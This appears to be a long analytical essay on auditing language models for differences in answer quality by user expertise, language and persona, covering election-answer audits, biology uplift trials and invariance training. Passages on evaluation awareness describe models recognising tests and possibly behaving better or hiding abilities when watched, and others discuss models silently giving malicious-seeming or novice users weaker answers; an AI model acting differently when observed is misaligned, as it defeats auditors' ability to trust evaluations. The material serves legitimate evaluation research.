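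Expert wording may change how often the model refuses. The model may answer a question about a lethal dose if it is worded as a pharmacist would ask it, but refuse if it is worded as a worried relative would. In other cases, technical terms may make a model more cautious. Either effect would change the participants' scores even if the answers the model gave were equally good. Researchers should mark every reply as correct, wrong, unclear or refused, and compare the refusal rates.

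Suppose the model refuses 10% of questions asked in a novice voice and none asked in an expert voice, and that non-experts get 40% of the refused questions right alone. To reach 62% overall, they must have scored 64.4% on the rest. If the refused questions were otherwise no harder, refusals explain 2.4 of the 8 points and worse answers explain the other 5.6. Models tend to refuse particular subjects, so the researchers need to check that assumption, which they can do by comparing the groups again on only the questions the model never refused in either voice.

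## What auditors, red-teamers and lay testers see

Auditors assess a system against a standard, red-teamers attack it to find weaknesses, and lay testers are ordinary people who try it and report what went wrong. All three interact with the model as users, so each group may get answers that another wouldn't.

An auditor's questions usually differ from a customer's in several ways. Auditors know the subject, so they word their questions precisely and include the details that matter. They often send questions in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query the model without the app. The model may then answer without the app's instructions or the account's memory.

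de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study of election answers for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, queried five of their six models through an API. They warn that it may lack the instructions, content filters and election safeguards that developers put in their apps. They also sent every question with no account, memory or earlier conversation. The missing safeguards could make the answers look worse than what voters get, and the missing history could make them look better.

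### Sounding like an expert and looking like a test

A model that suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better than usual or hide an ability, which misleads the auditor. Even when the model takes the auditor for an ordinary customer, how expert the auditor seems can distort the audit.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. The models' AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The researchers had picked the questions that worked best for each model,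 so the scores are closer to the most a model can do than to what it does unprompted. They did not test whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

An auditor can't rely on a model's answers to show that it has detected a test. In Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a probe on the activations of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a language model used as a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. The real prompts came from WildChat and the tests from benchmarks, so the probe may have partly detected differences in style.

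Style is a problem for auditors too, because the same features can make a user seem expert and a conversation seem like a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked models whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, with spontaneous phrasing or an informal tone, and this was among the questions chosen for four of the six models in their main comparison. A tidy, complete question may therefore make the user seem more expert and the conversation more like a test, while a rambling message with spelling mistakes does the reverse. If the model answers the tidy question better, the auditor can't tell which impression was responsible.

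Auditors can separate the effects of perceived expertise and evaluation awareness with a two-by-two design like the one for oversight experiments. They would ask the same question in a novice voice and an expert voice, each with and without obvious signs of a test, such as lettered answer options and a request to reply with one letter. If the score changes with the voice in both formats, perceived expertise is the better explanation. If it changes with the format in both voices, evaluation awareness may be the reason, but the format may also make the question easier or harder.

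### What expert and novice testers find

Experts get different answers than non-experts, ask different questions and notice different faults. The largest comparison is *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, in which language models played 8 experts, 17 intermediates and 7 novices. Each simulated tester held one conversation with GPT-5.4 and one with DeepSeek V3.2 on each of 15 tasks, such as fixing a software fault or getting health information, for a total of 960 conversations. After each reply, the tester gave a score and noted any problems.

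Experts gave an average score of 0.807 out of 1 and novices 0.837. Experts reported 114 categories of issue and novices 60. The experts held slightly more conversations, but that explains only a little of the difference. Both groups rated about the same share of issues as high-impact (52% to 54%), so the experts' additional issues weren't just minor complaints.

Part of the difference arose because testers judged the same text differently. In one example, a simulated technology chief and a simulated student received the same generic guide to an account error. The technology chief gave it 0.4 because it ignored the error code in the question. The student gave it 0.8 but wanted more explanation of the cause.

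The conversations themselves also differed. Another model scored all 960 transcripts without being told who the testers were, and it still rated the experts' conversations slightly lower, at 0.909 against 0.934. Experts tended to ask harder questions, and the model being tested gave weaker answers to them. If the only difference were that novices got worse answers, the novices' conversations would have scored lower instead. This result doesn't rule out worse answers for novices, because a tester or grader without an answer key can easily miss a fact that the model left out.

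In one pair of conversations, an expert and a novice each tried to find the cause of intermittent timeouts in a computer system. The expert described the affected services and the pattern of failures in the first message, and finished in 5 turns with a score of 0.94. The novice gave no technical details and took 17 turns, ending with a score of 0.91. An auditor who read only the expert's transcript would not learn how much work the novice had to do to get help.

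These results are better evidence of what to look for than of how many faults people would find. Nobody checked that the reported issues were real. When a weaker model played the testers on three of the tasks, the gap between expert and novice scores almost vanished, so the result depends on how well a model can act as an expert. The study also had 43 people talk to GPT-5.4. Their scores differed from the simulated testers' scores about as much as from one another's, but their messages averaged 98 characters, while the simulated testers' averaged over 200. After reading the simulated testers' notes, 41% of the people said the simulated testers had found issues they missed, and 19% said they had found issues the simulated testers missed.

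The study also suggests that auditors shouldn't stop testing as soon as the average score settles. With eight simulated testers, the score's reliability had reached 82% of its maximum, but the testers had found only 42% of the distinct issues found by the full panel of 32. A control with 32 identical testers and no personas showed the same pattern, which therefore comes mostly from having more conversations.

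### Testers who sound malicious

Red-teamers often pretend to have bad intentions to find out whether the model will help people who do. The pretence can change the answers even when the model doesn't refuse.

Researchers writing on an online forum in 2026 tested this with two versions each of 494 medical questions from HealthBench. Both versions had the same medical content. In one pair, a woman sorting receipts notices that her 76-year-old husband has woken up with slurred speech. The receipts are for a charity drive in one version, and in the other they are fakes that hide her theft of donations. The researchers excluded every question on which a model refused to answer or spent about as much of its answer on ethics as on medicine.

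The answers to the apparently dishonest users were shorter and made fewer points, so they scored lower, but the points were no less likely to be correct. Models that other people had modified to rarely refuse showed similar results. The effects were small and not consistent across models, and HealthBench tends to reward long answers, which exaggerates any loss of detail. In a similar test with literature reviews, models cited fewer papers for users who seemed to be bad people, but again not consistently.

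This resembles the omission of the binge-eating drug in answers to patients, except that here the model seems to respond to the user's character instead of their expertise. The reason is unclear. For instance, the model might be partly refusing without indicating that it is, or the effect might come from a difference between the two versions that the researchers missed.

For red-teamers, the finding means that an incomplete answer to a malicious-sounding user may be evidence about the model's safeguards, and a report should present it that way. It isn't good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Test format also matters. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science, the researchers found no drop in accuracy for users who seemed to be terrorists or criminals once a model had agreed to answer. The exceptions were two Llama models, which more often gave answers in the wrong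 format.

Testers who want to know how well a model serves the public have the opposite concern. If they use a threatening or criminal character to make their questions more interesting, the model may leave out information it would have given ordinary users. Because any added background can change the answers, they can also ask each question with a personal detail that is equally long and irrelevant but reflects nothing bad about the user, then compare the answers.

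### When two audits disagree and both are right

The simulated experts reported more kinds of fault than the novices, but the reverse could happen when a model gives lay people worse answers.

Suppose a city offers residents a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefits. Benefits lawyers write 400 questions, send them through the API and find 12 wrong or incomplete answers, or 3%. A consumer group recruits residents, who ask 400 questions of their own in the app and report 72 bad answers, or 18%. The company says the residents misunderstood the chatbot, and the consumer group says the lawyers' audit was a whitewash.

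The two sides agree to have the lawyers mark the residents' transcripts. The lawyers confirm 60 of the 72 reported errors. In the other 12, the chatbot was right. They also find 20 bad answers that the residents accepted, mostly because they didn't know that an exception applied to them. The chatbot therefore gave 80 bad answers, or 20%. The residents' total of 72 was close to this, although they had misjudged 32 answers.

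Next, the lawyers reword the residents' questions as a lawyer would ask them, keeping the facts the same, and send them to the chatbot again by both routes.

| Questions | Voice | Route | Bad answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' | Residents' own | App | 80 (20%) |
| Residents' | Expert | App | 48 (12%) |
| Residents' | Expert | API | 36 (9%) |
| Lawyers' | Expert | API | 12 (3%) |

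Of the 17-point gap between the two audits, 8 points come from the voice, 3 from the route and 6 from the questions themselves. With 400 questions, the 3 points could easily be chance, and part of the 8 may come from clearer wording. The lawyers were right that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes when a lawyer asks about matters lawyers consider important, but residents get a bad answer about one time in five, as the consumer group said. The city built the chatbot for residents, so it should use the one-in-five figure to decide whether to keep the chatbot online.

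Neither group could have worked this out alone, because the residents missed a quarter of the bad answers they received and the lawyers saw those answers only when they read the residents' transcripts.

### Election answers in English and Spanish

An audit by de la Fuente and colleagues found a gap of this kind between English and Spanish. In June 2026 they tested the default free versions of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, with web search switched on. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether the user can vote by mail, and five loaded questions that implied a false or disputed claim, such as that fraud is widespread. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, for 2,400 answers in total.

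Researchers first used official sources to compile full answers to the ordinary questions. A language model then pointed out possible errors and omissions in each reply, and seven analysts made the final judgements. A reply counted as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still fail, for example by missing a deadline.

Across the six models, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. About 10 points of that 16-point gap came from incomplete or unclear answers, and the rest from outdated or false information. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so their length wouldn't have revealed the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, a difference that could be chance with 150 questions per language, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%.

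A red team that tried only the loaded questions would have missed the gap, which was in routine questions, where voters most need the details. On the loaded questions, the models rejected the false claims in 91% of their English answers and 89% of their Spanish ones. Well-known fraud claims may be easy to refute in either language because fact-checkers and news organisations have written a lot about them.

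The study also shows how an expert's question can fail to reveal an omission. Voters in Utah have to write four digits from an identification document on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked specifically about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and 4 of those explained the signature check. An auditor who knows the rule would naturally ask about it directly and conclude that the models know it, and so would miss how often they leave it out when voters who have never heard of it ask broader questions.

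Spanish-speaking voters got worse answers, but this isn't clean evidence that answer quality depends on who the model thinks is asking. A question in Spanish may suggest something about the person, but it also changes which words the model processes and which web pages it finds. Search probably matters, because answers that cited no sources were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. On the loaded questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of the English ones. To test whether the model's idea of the user also matters, an auditor could ask in English and state that the user's first language is Spanish.

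A similar test by researchers and two news organisations, Proof News and Factchequeado, had already found a gap before the 2024 election. Fortune (2024) reported that more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The two studies used different models and marking schemes, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has narrowed.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. But they think their results may be a best case, because real users ask follow-up questions and have saved profiles, which could lower the quality of the answers further.

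### An audit procedure

An audit of how well a model serves different people can follow these steps.

1. **Choose the voices.** Include a specialist, a typical user and the group most likely to get poor answers, using real messages as a guide. Add every language that the product claims to support. Apply the same-answer check to every question, and keep some broad questions that don't mention the exception being tested.
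2. **Prepare the accounts.** Use some fresh accounts and some aged ones, which have had a few weeks of ordinary conversations in one voice. Keep the topics of those conversations the same across voices, and read any notes that the memory has stored.
3. **Choose the route.** Put the most important questions to the version of the app that the public uses, including the free version if most people have that. Use the API for the larger set, and repeat a sample of it in the app to see whether the route matters.
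4. **Repeat the key questions.** Ask each one several times in every voice and from both kinds of account, in random order.
5. **Mark the answers without knowing the voice.** Give the markers a neutral version of the question and have them record whether each answer is complete, incomplete, wrong or refused.
6. **Report results by voice.** Give the score for each voice, account type and route before any average, together with the number of questions and repeats.

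If an aged account receives hundreds of test questions, its memory will fill with them, and the model may treat its owner as a tester. It is better to spread the questions across several matched accounts, with a few for each. Clearing the memory between questions may not fully work. De la Fuente and colleagues questioned Meta's chatbot by hand because it had no comparable API. They used its reset command after every question but couldn't confirm that the command removed everything.

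De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once. That is enough to show a large average gap across 900 answers per language, but not to show that a particular model reliably fails on a particular question.

If the audit asks the same questions in both voices, let $b$ be the share of questions that the model gets right only in the expert voice, and $c$ the share that it gets right only in the novice voice. The gap between the voices is then $b - c$, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about

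$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

questions. If the model gets 10% right only for the expert and 5% right only for the novice, the gap is 5 points and $n$ is about 470. With different questions for each voice and accuracies of 90% and 85%, the auditor would need about 680 per voice. A small audit with 50 questions can find serious individual failures, but it can't show that the voices get equally good answers.

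### Whose experience the rules cover

The Illinois law on frontier AI, which began as SB 315, is one of the first to require independent audits. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, large developers of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

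These audits are mainly about compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the auditor's tasks, which include judging whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assessing its internal controls and governance, and identifying material deviations from the requirements. An auditor could do all of this from documents and interviews without asking the model any questions, let alone questions worded as a novice would word them.

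The law requires a developer's transparency report to list the languages a model supports and its intended uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Listing Spanish as a supported language doesn't show how accurate the model is in Spanish. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate first passed defined catastrophic risk partly in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A chatbot that omits deadlines from its answers to Spanish-speaking voters falls well below that threshold.

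Lawmakers had reasons for this focus, since the law is about large-scale disasters and consumer protection law already covers many other harms. But passing the annual audit doesn't show that a company's model works equally well for everyone. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that reporting on reliability around elections is still voluntary, and they recommend extending risk assessments and researcher access to harms that aren't catastrophic.

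Voluntary arrangements, such as the White House accord of September 2026 and the embedding of outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, could cover differences in the answers users receive if their terms include it. An evaluator inside a company could in principle compare the answers that different groups of real users get, with their accounts and memories intact. An outside auditor can only imitate those conditions. But someone has to ask the evaluator to look at ordinary users' answers as well as at dangerous abilities.

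## Reading misuse studies that use novices

Developers and governments need to know how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm, for instance with a biological weapon. They often estimate this with an uplift study, in which researchers set two groups the same task and give one of them a model as well as the internet and the other only the internet. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and researchers often express it as a ratio:

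$$U = \frac{\text{success rate with the model}}{\text{success rate without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Some researchers use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, harmful or not, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead.

Researchers recruit novices because a lack of expertise has kept most people from misusing biology. Specialists are rare, so a model that let untrained people do specialist work would greatly increase the number who could cause harm. The tasks in these trials are safe substitutes that require similar skills.

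Giving worse answers because of how someone writes harms patients, but it reduces harm when a novice is attempting something dangerous. A small uplift in a study of novices might therefore come partly from the model giving them worse answers, and that protection may not last.

### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks without instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results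 did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

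With so few successes, a couple of people can reverse the result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the study team's own account, makes this point. If two more people with models had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Given the five successes in the group without models, 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to pass the trial's statistical test. That is 2.6 times the success rate without models, so the trial would have missed most smaller effects.

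Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Using the rate they saw without models, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. This uses more of the data, because far more people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole sequence. They estimated that AI models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

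People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence. Still, the result suggests that models helped people get started.

These novices differed from the people who get the worst answers from models in other studies. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, and all knew enough English to follow technical instructions. Everyone had also received four hours of training in using language models. Their questions may have shown that they were new to laboratory work, but probably didn't make them seem uneducated.

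### A trial on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in a study with no laboratory work. Fifty-seven novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, a ratio of about 3.4.

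On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than novices did with models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of them.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 10.7 (average model), 21.1 (best model) |

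The last row seems to show that people added something, but a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They had asked participants not to look at the answers and believe that they complied.

How models respond to novices is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall in the second and third rows. Participants had the exam questions in front of them, and 80.5% of those with models asked for a direct answer at some point, for example by pasting in the question, which gave the model a specialist's wording. People probably lost points when they judged the answers. Most tried to verify what the models told them, about half were unsure which model to believe, and Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with better scores. The models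 alone also had an advantage if the comparison uses the best-scoring model, since participants couldn't know in advance which one that would be.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This doesn't show that a novice with a model is as capable as an expert, because the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the tests.

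One task shows how much the comparison group matters. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people without models scored 58.2%, compared with 53.4% for people with them. Models probably help less when someone already has the right source.

Participants in the laboratory trial had a short statement of each goal rather than a question they could paste. They had to work out what to ask, so their own wording and misunderstandings reached the model far more often. They also had to do hands-on work. Either difference could explain why uplift was smaller in the laboratory.

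### Why uplift can be small

A model may not help a novice much because it lacks the knowledge, because safeguards make it refuse, because it gives novices weaker answers, or because people ask badly or misuse what it tells them. A rough formula shows why a trial can't tell these apart. Let $G$ be the number of percentage points by which ideal advice, perfectly used, would raise the success rate. Then

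$$\text{gain} = G \times k \times a \times v \times h$$

where $k$ is the share of the needed facts that the model knows, $a$ the share of those that it doesn't refuse to discuss, $v$ the share of the remainder that it gives a novice correctly and completely, and $h$ the share that people ask for properly and put to use. Real trials are messier, because a vague question can also cause a refusal or a weak answer.

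Suppose $G$ is 40 points. If one of the four shares is 0.25 and the others are 1, the trial result is a gain of 10 points whichever share is 0.25, but the risk depends on which one it is.

| Why the gain is small | What it means for risk | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Low for every user of this model, until a better one arrives | The model fails even on well-written questions |
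| Safeguards refuse | Low while the safeguards hold, and no guide to models without them | Transcripts contain refusals, and results improve when researchers switch the safeguards off |
| The model gives novices weaker answers | Lower for people who seem like novices, higher for everyone else | The same questions get better answers in a specialist's wording |
| People ask badly or misuse answers | Likely to rise as people gain practice and products become easier to use | Transcripts contain vague questions, or good advice that people didn't follow |

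$G$ itself can be small if success depends more on manual skill than on information. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, possibly because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Weaker answers for novices would be the least dependable of these protections. If models raise novices' success rate from 20% to 30%, the uplift ratio is 1.5. If the models gave those novices only half the useful answers they would give someone who sounded like a specialist, a novice who sounded like one could gain 20 points, for a ratio of 2. Novices pick up a field's vocabulary as they work, so the protection might wear off for the most persistent ones.

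A new model could also remove this behaviour. Random user profiles, for example, reduced Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy far more than its successor's. A similar change on dangerous topics could increase uplift even if the model had learned nothing new. Developers don't design or test this behaviour as a safeguard, so they could lose it without noticing. A developer that corrects the problem for patients and students should repeat its misuse tests afterwards.

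### What transcripts and model-alone scores can reveal

The transcripts from the laboratory trial give some evidence about causes. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models for one core task. They struggled with another that required the models to analyse technical data and recommend specific materials, which the models often got wrong. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

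So the models did give bad answers, but Hong and colleagues didn't test whether a specialist would have got better ones. They suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. They also suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to novices, because experts write the questions in technical language. Two of their findings are weak evidence that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, and people who used models more were not significantly more successful on the task where the researchers checked this.

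To measure the quality of the answers directly, researchers could send the participants' messages to the model again, both as written and in a specialist's wording, as in the design for oversight experiments, and have specialists grade the answers. If the reworded messages got better answers, weaker answers for novices would explain part of the low uplift. If both versions got poor answers but the model correctly answered a complete, expert-written question on the same point, the participants had probably left out something important. If the model also got the expert-written question wrong, it probably lacked the knowledge. The answers could be sensitive, so this work would need the same restrictions as the original trial.

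Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day and attended about 37 sessions, which comes to more than 60,000 messages for the group. Reading them all would be a large job, so a random sample of a few hundred, spread across participants, would be a better start. In a piece on the trial's lessons published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's authors lists finding the bad advice in hundreds of pages of transcripts among the problems still to solve. He puts the cost of the whole trial at $1.9 million. A replay would cost far less.

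Scores for the model alone help to estimate $k$, but a low score can reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge. On one long task, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average. A reader who saw only that average might conclude that the models knew little.

Their main finding about safeguards should also be read with caution. They report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This figure comes from a language model's reading of the participants' notes, not a count of refusals, and someone who met a refusal might not have mentioned it. The same kind of reading gave the label "LLM refusal" to 22.1% of participants without models and 24.7% of those with them. Participants without models had no model that could refuse, so the label either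 means something else or is unreliable.

Neither study reported how the quality of the models' answers varied with participants' skill. Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of using a model depended on biology experience, but only on the task that most people completed, and they measured task success rather than answer quality. They found no significant difference. Most participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the test mostly compared novices with slightly more experienced novices. Zhang and colleagues gave the written questions to people without science training and the coding tasks to people with it, so the two groups can't be compared.

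In an older study, from 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Experts might gain more because they ask better questions, judge answers better or get better answers, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

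These studies would be more useful if they reported more about their participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of models, asks evaluators to state how they defined "novice". It also warns that people in the internet-only group may encounter AI through search engines or use a chatbot after hours, which would make uplift look smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report of a small pilot, recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. Education, fluency in the language of the study and experience with the subject are the useful details for questions about how models treat novices.

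### Novice trials and expert tests in system cards

Developers publish their own safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models, and novice trials have influenced their decisions. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published studies, Anthropic's 2025 tests found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe those tests as novice trials that contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4. They also note that earlier trials like these had only about 8 to 10 participants.

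Two evaluations from 2026 relied mainly on experts. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 33-person trial in which PhD-level biologists drew up plans for catastrophic biological scenarios, to see how much a model would help them. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a ratio of 1.7, though none of the plans was judged fully workable. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex included a benchmark on laboratory protocols that involved no users, in which the model scored 43.8% and experts 54%.

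The problem of weaker answers for novices affects expert trials and specialist-written benchmarks less, because their questions already sound expert. Both give a better estimate than novice trials of the most a model can contribute, which a developer needs to know before ruling out a risk. They are poor evidence of how many untrained people could use that ability, which a novice trial tests directly.

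Novices can also score low for different reasons. If the model fails well-written questions from specialists, novices are unlikely to get much from it. If the model does well on those questions but novices still gain little, the risk depends on why. A system card that relies on a novice trial to show low risk should therefore report the model's score without a novice, its refusal rate, and how its answers change when a specialist words the same questions.

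Developers have a practical reason to use benchmarks and small trials. According to the METR post, companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

### Two readings of the null result

The reassuring reading of the laboratory trial is that it gives direct evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without them, and the novices did far worse in both groups. The pooled estimate makes an average effect larger than 2.6-fold unlikely. The tasks may also have been easier than real misuse, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials, and worked on simplified versions of some tasks.

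On the cautious reading, the trial was too small to show much and may understate what models can do. It could easily have missed a doubling of success, and most of its secondary measures favoured the models. The participants were also still learning to use the models. The METR post argues that trials like this measure a model's ability together with people's skill at using it, so they may underestimate what a more practised group could achieve. The post also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials under- or overestimate real-world effects.

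I think each reading is right about a different claim. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect for novices like these using those models. It is weak evidence that models are harmless to release, because we can learn little from it about skilled users and nothing about later models, and nobody has checked whether the participants got weaker answers than a specialist would have.

The distinction matters for policy because people change their risk estimates in response to these trials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the 2025 results and saw one another's forecasts, but that agreement can't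 be more reliable than the trial itself.

No one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. That plan assumes a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem, which it can't do once anyone can download the model's parameters.

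## Keeping correctness the same for every user

A developer that finds its model answering novices worse should aim for content invariance, meaning that only the wording and level of detail depend on the user. A villager and a neuroscientist who ask on which day ovulation usually occurs should both be told the correct day, though the neuroscientist's answer may also name the hormones.

This applies only when two people are asking the same question, and sometimes a fact about the user is part of the question. For example, whether ibuprofen is safe depends on whether the user is pregnant. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) similarly argue in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the facts about a warranty or a company's policies should not vary with the customer, while medical advice should take account of age, other illnesses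 and pregnancy.

A model that gives every user the same wrong answer is perfectly invariant, so developers have to pursue accuracy as well as invariance. Some ways of improving one reduce the other.

### Fixes that need no training

The easiest fix is to add an instruction to the prompt. Before their main experiments, Akpinar and colleagues ran Claude models with and without a prompt that described the model as an objective question-answering assistant meant to give accurate, clear and concise answers. The prompt did not mention user profiles. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when a random profile preceded each question.

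| Model | Change caused by the profile, no instruction | Change caused by the profile, with instruction | Accuracy with instruction, no profile and random profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.16% | 57.93% | 12.17%, 5.12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.14% | 0.3% | 31.53%, 31.43% |

The changes are relative to the model's own score with no profile. With the instruction, Claude 3 Sonnet's score still fell by 7.05 points from 12.17, a drop of 57.93%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the instruction removed nearly all of the change. However, a 0.3% change in the average doesn't mean that every user got the same answers, because some answers may have flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

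The change was smaller when the profile fitted the question. For these profiles, the instruction reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's change from 4.5% to 1.2% on GPQA and from 1.6% to 0.5% on TabFact. Akpinar and colleagues also report that it did not significantly harm performance in other conditions.

This test provides little evidence about perceived expertise, because the comparison covered only random profiles and profiles that fitted the question. For the profiles that varied authority, reading level or credulity, the instruction was always on, so nobody knows how much it helped. It was clearly not enough, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost half its SimpleQA score for credulous users.

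Akpinar and colleagues also suggest removing information about the user from the model's input. They did not test this, and they warn that its effect on real products is uncertain, partly because companies rarely explain how their products use this information.

One design would use two steps. A program first removes the biography and rewrites the message in a neutral voice, and the model answers that version. The model is then given the original message and adapts the wording of its answer to the reader. The program could remove facts the answer depends on, such as a pregnancy or an allergy, and the model could still drop a warning in the second step if the reader seems unlikely to understand it. The same-answer check can help catch both errors.

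Giving the model no user profile is a safer default than presenting every user as an expert. Even a profile that describes an educated person can lower a model's accuracy, as happened with Llama 3's science scores.

Removing cues gets harder as a conversation goes on, because the user's vocabulary, mistakes and follow-up questions are spread through the whole text. A model that ignored these cues on its own would be more dependable, but it would need training to do so.

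### A training objective for invariance

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model's answers are bad. To train for invariance, a developer can add a penalty for treating users differently:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{task}}\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,u,u'}\Big[D\big(p_\theta(c \mid x,u)\,\|\,p_\theta(c \mid x,u')\big)\Big]$$

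Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. The second term compares the model's answer probabilities when two users, $u$ and $u'$, ask the same question $x$. The probability that the model's answer has content $c$ when user $u$ asks is $p_\theta(c \mid x,u)$. The divergence $D$ measures how far apart the two users' probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

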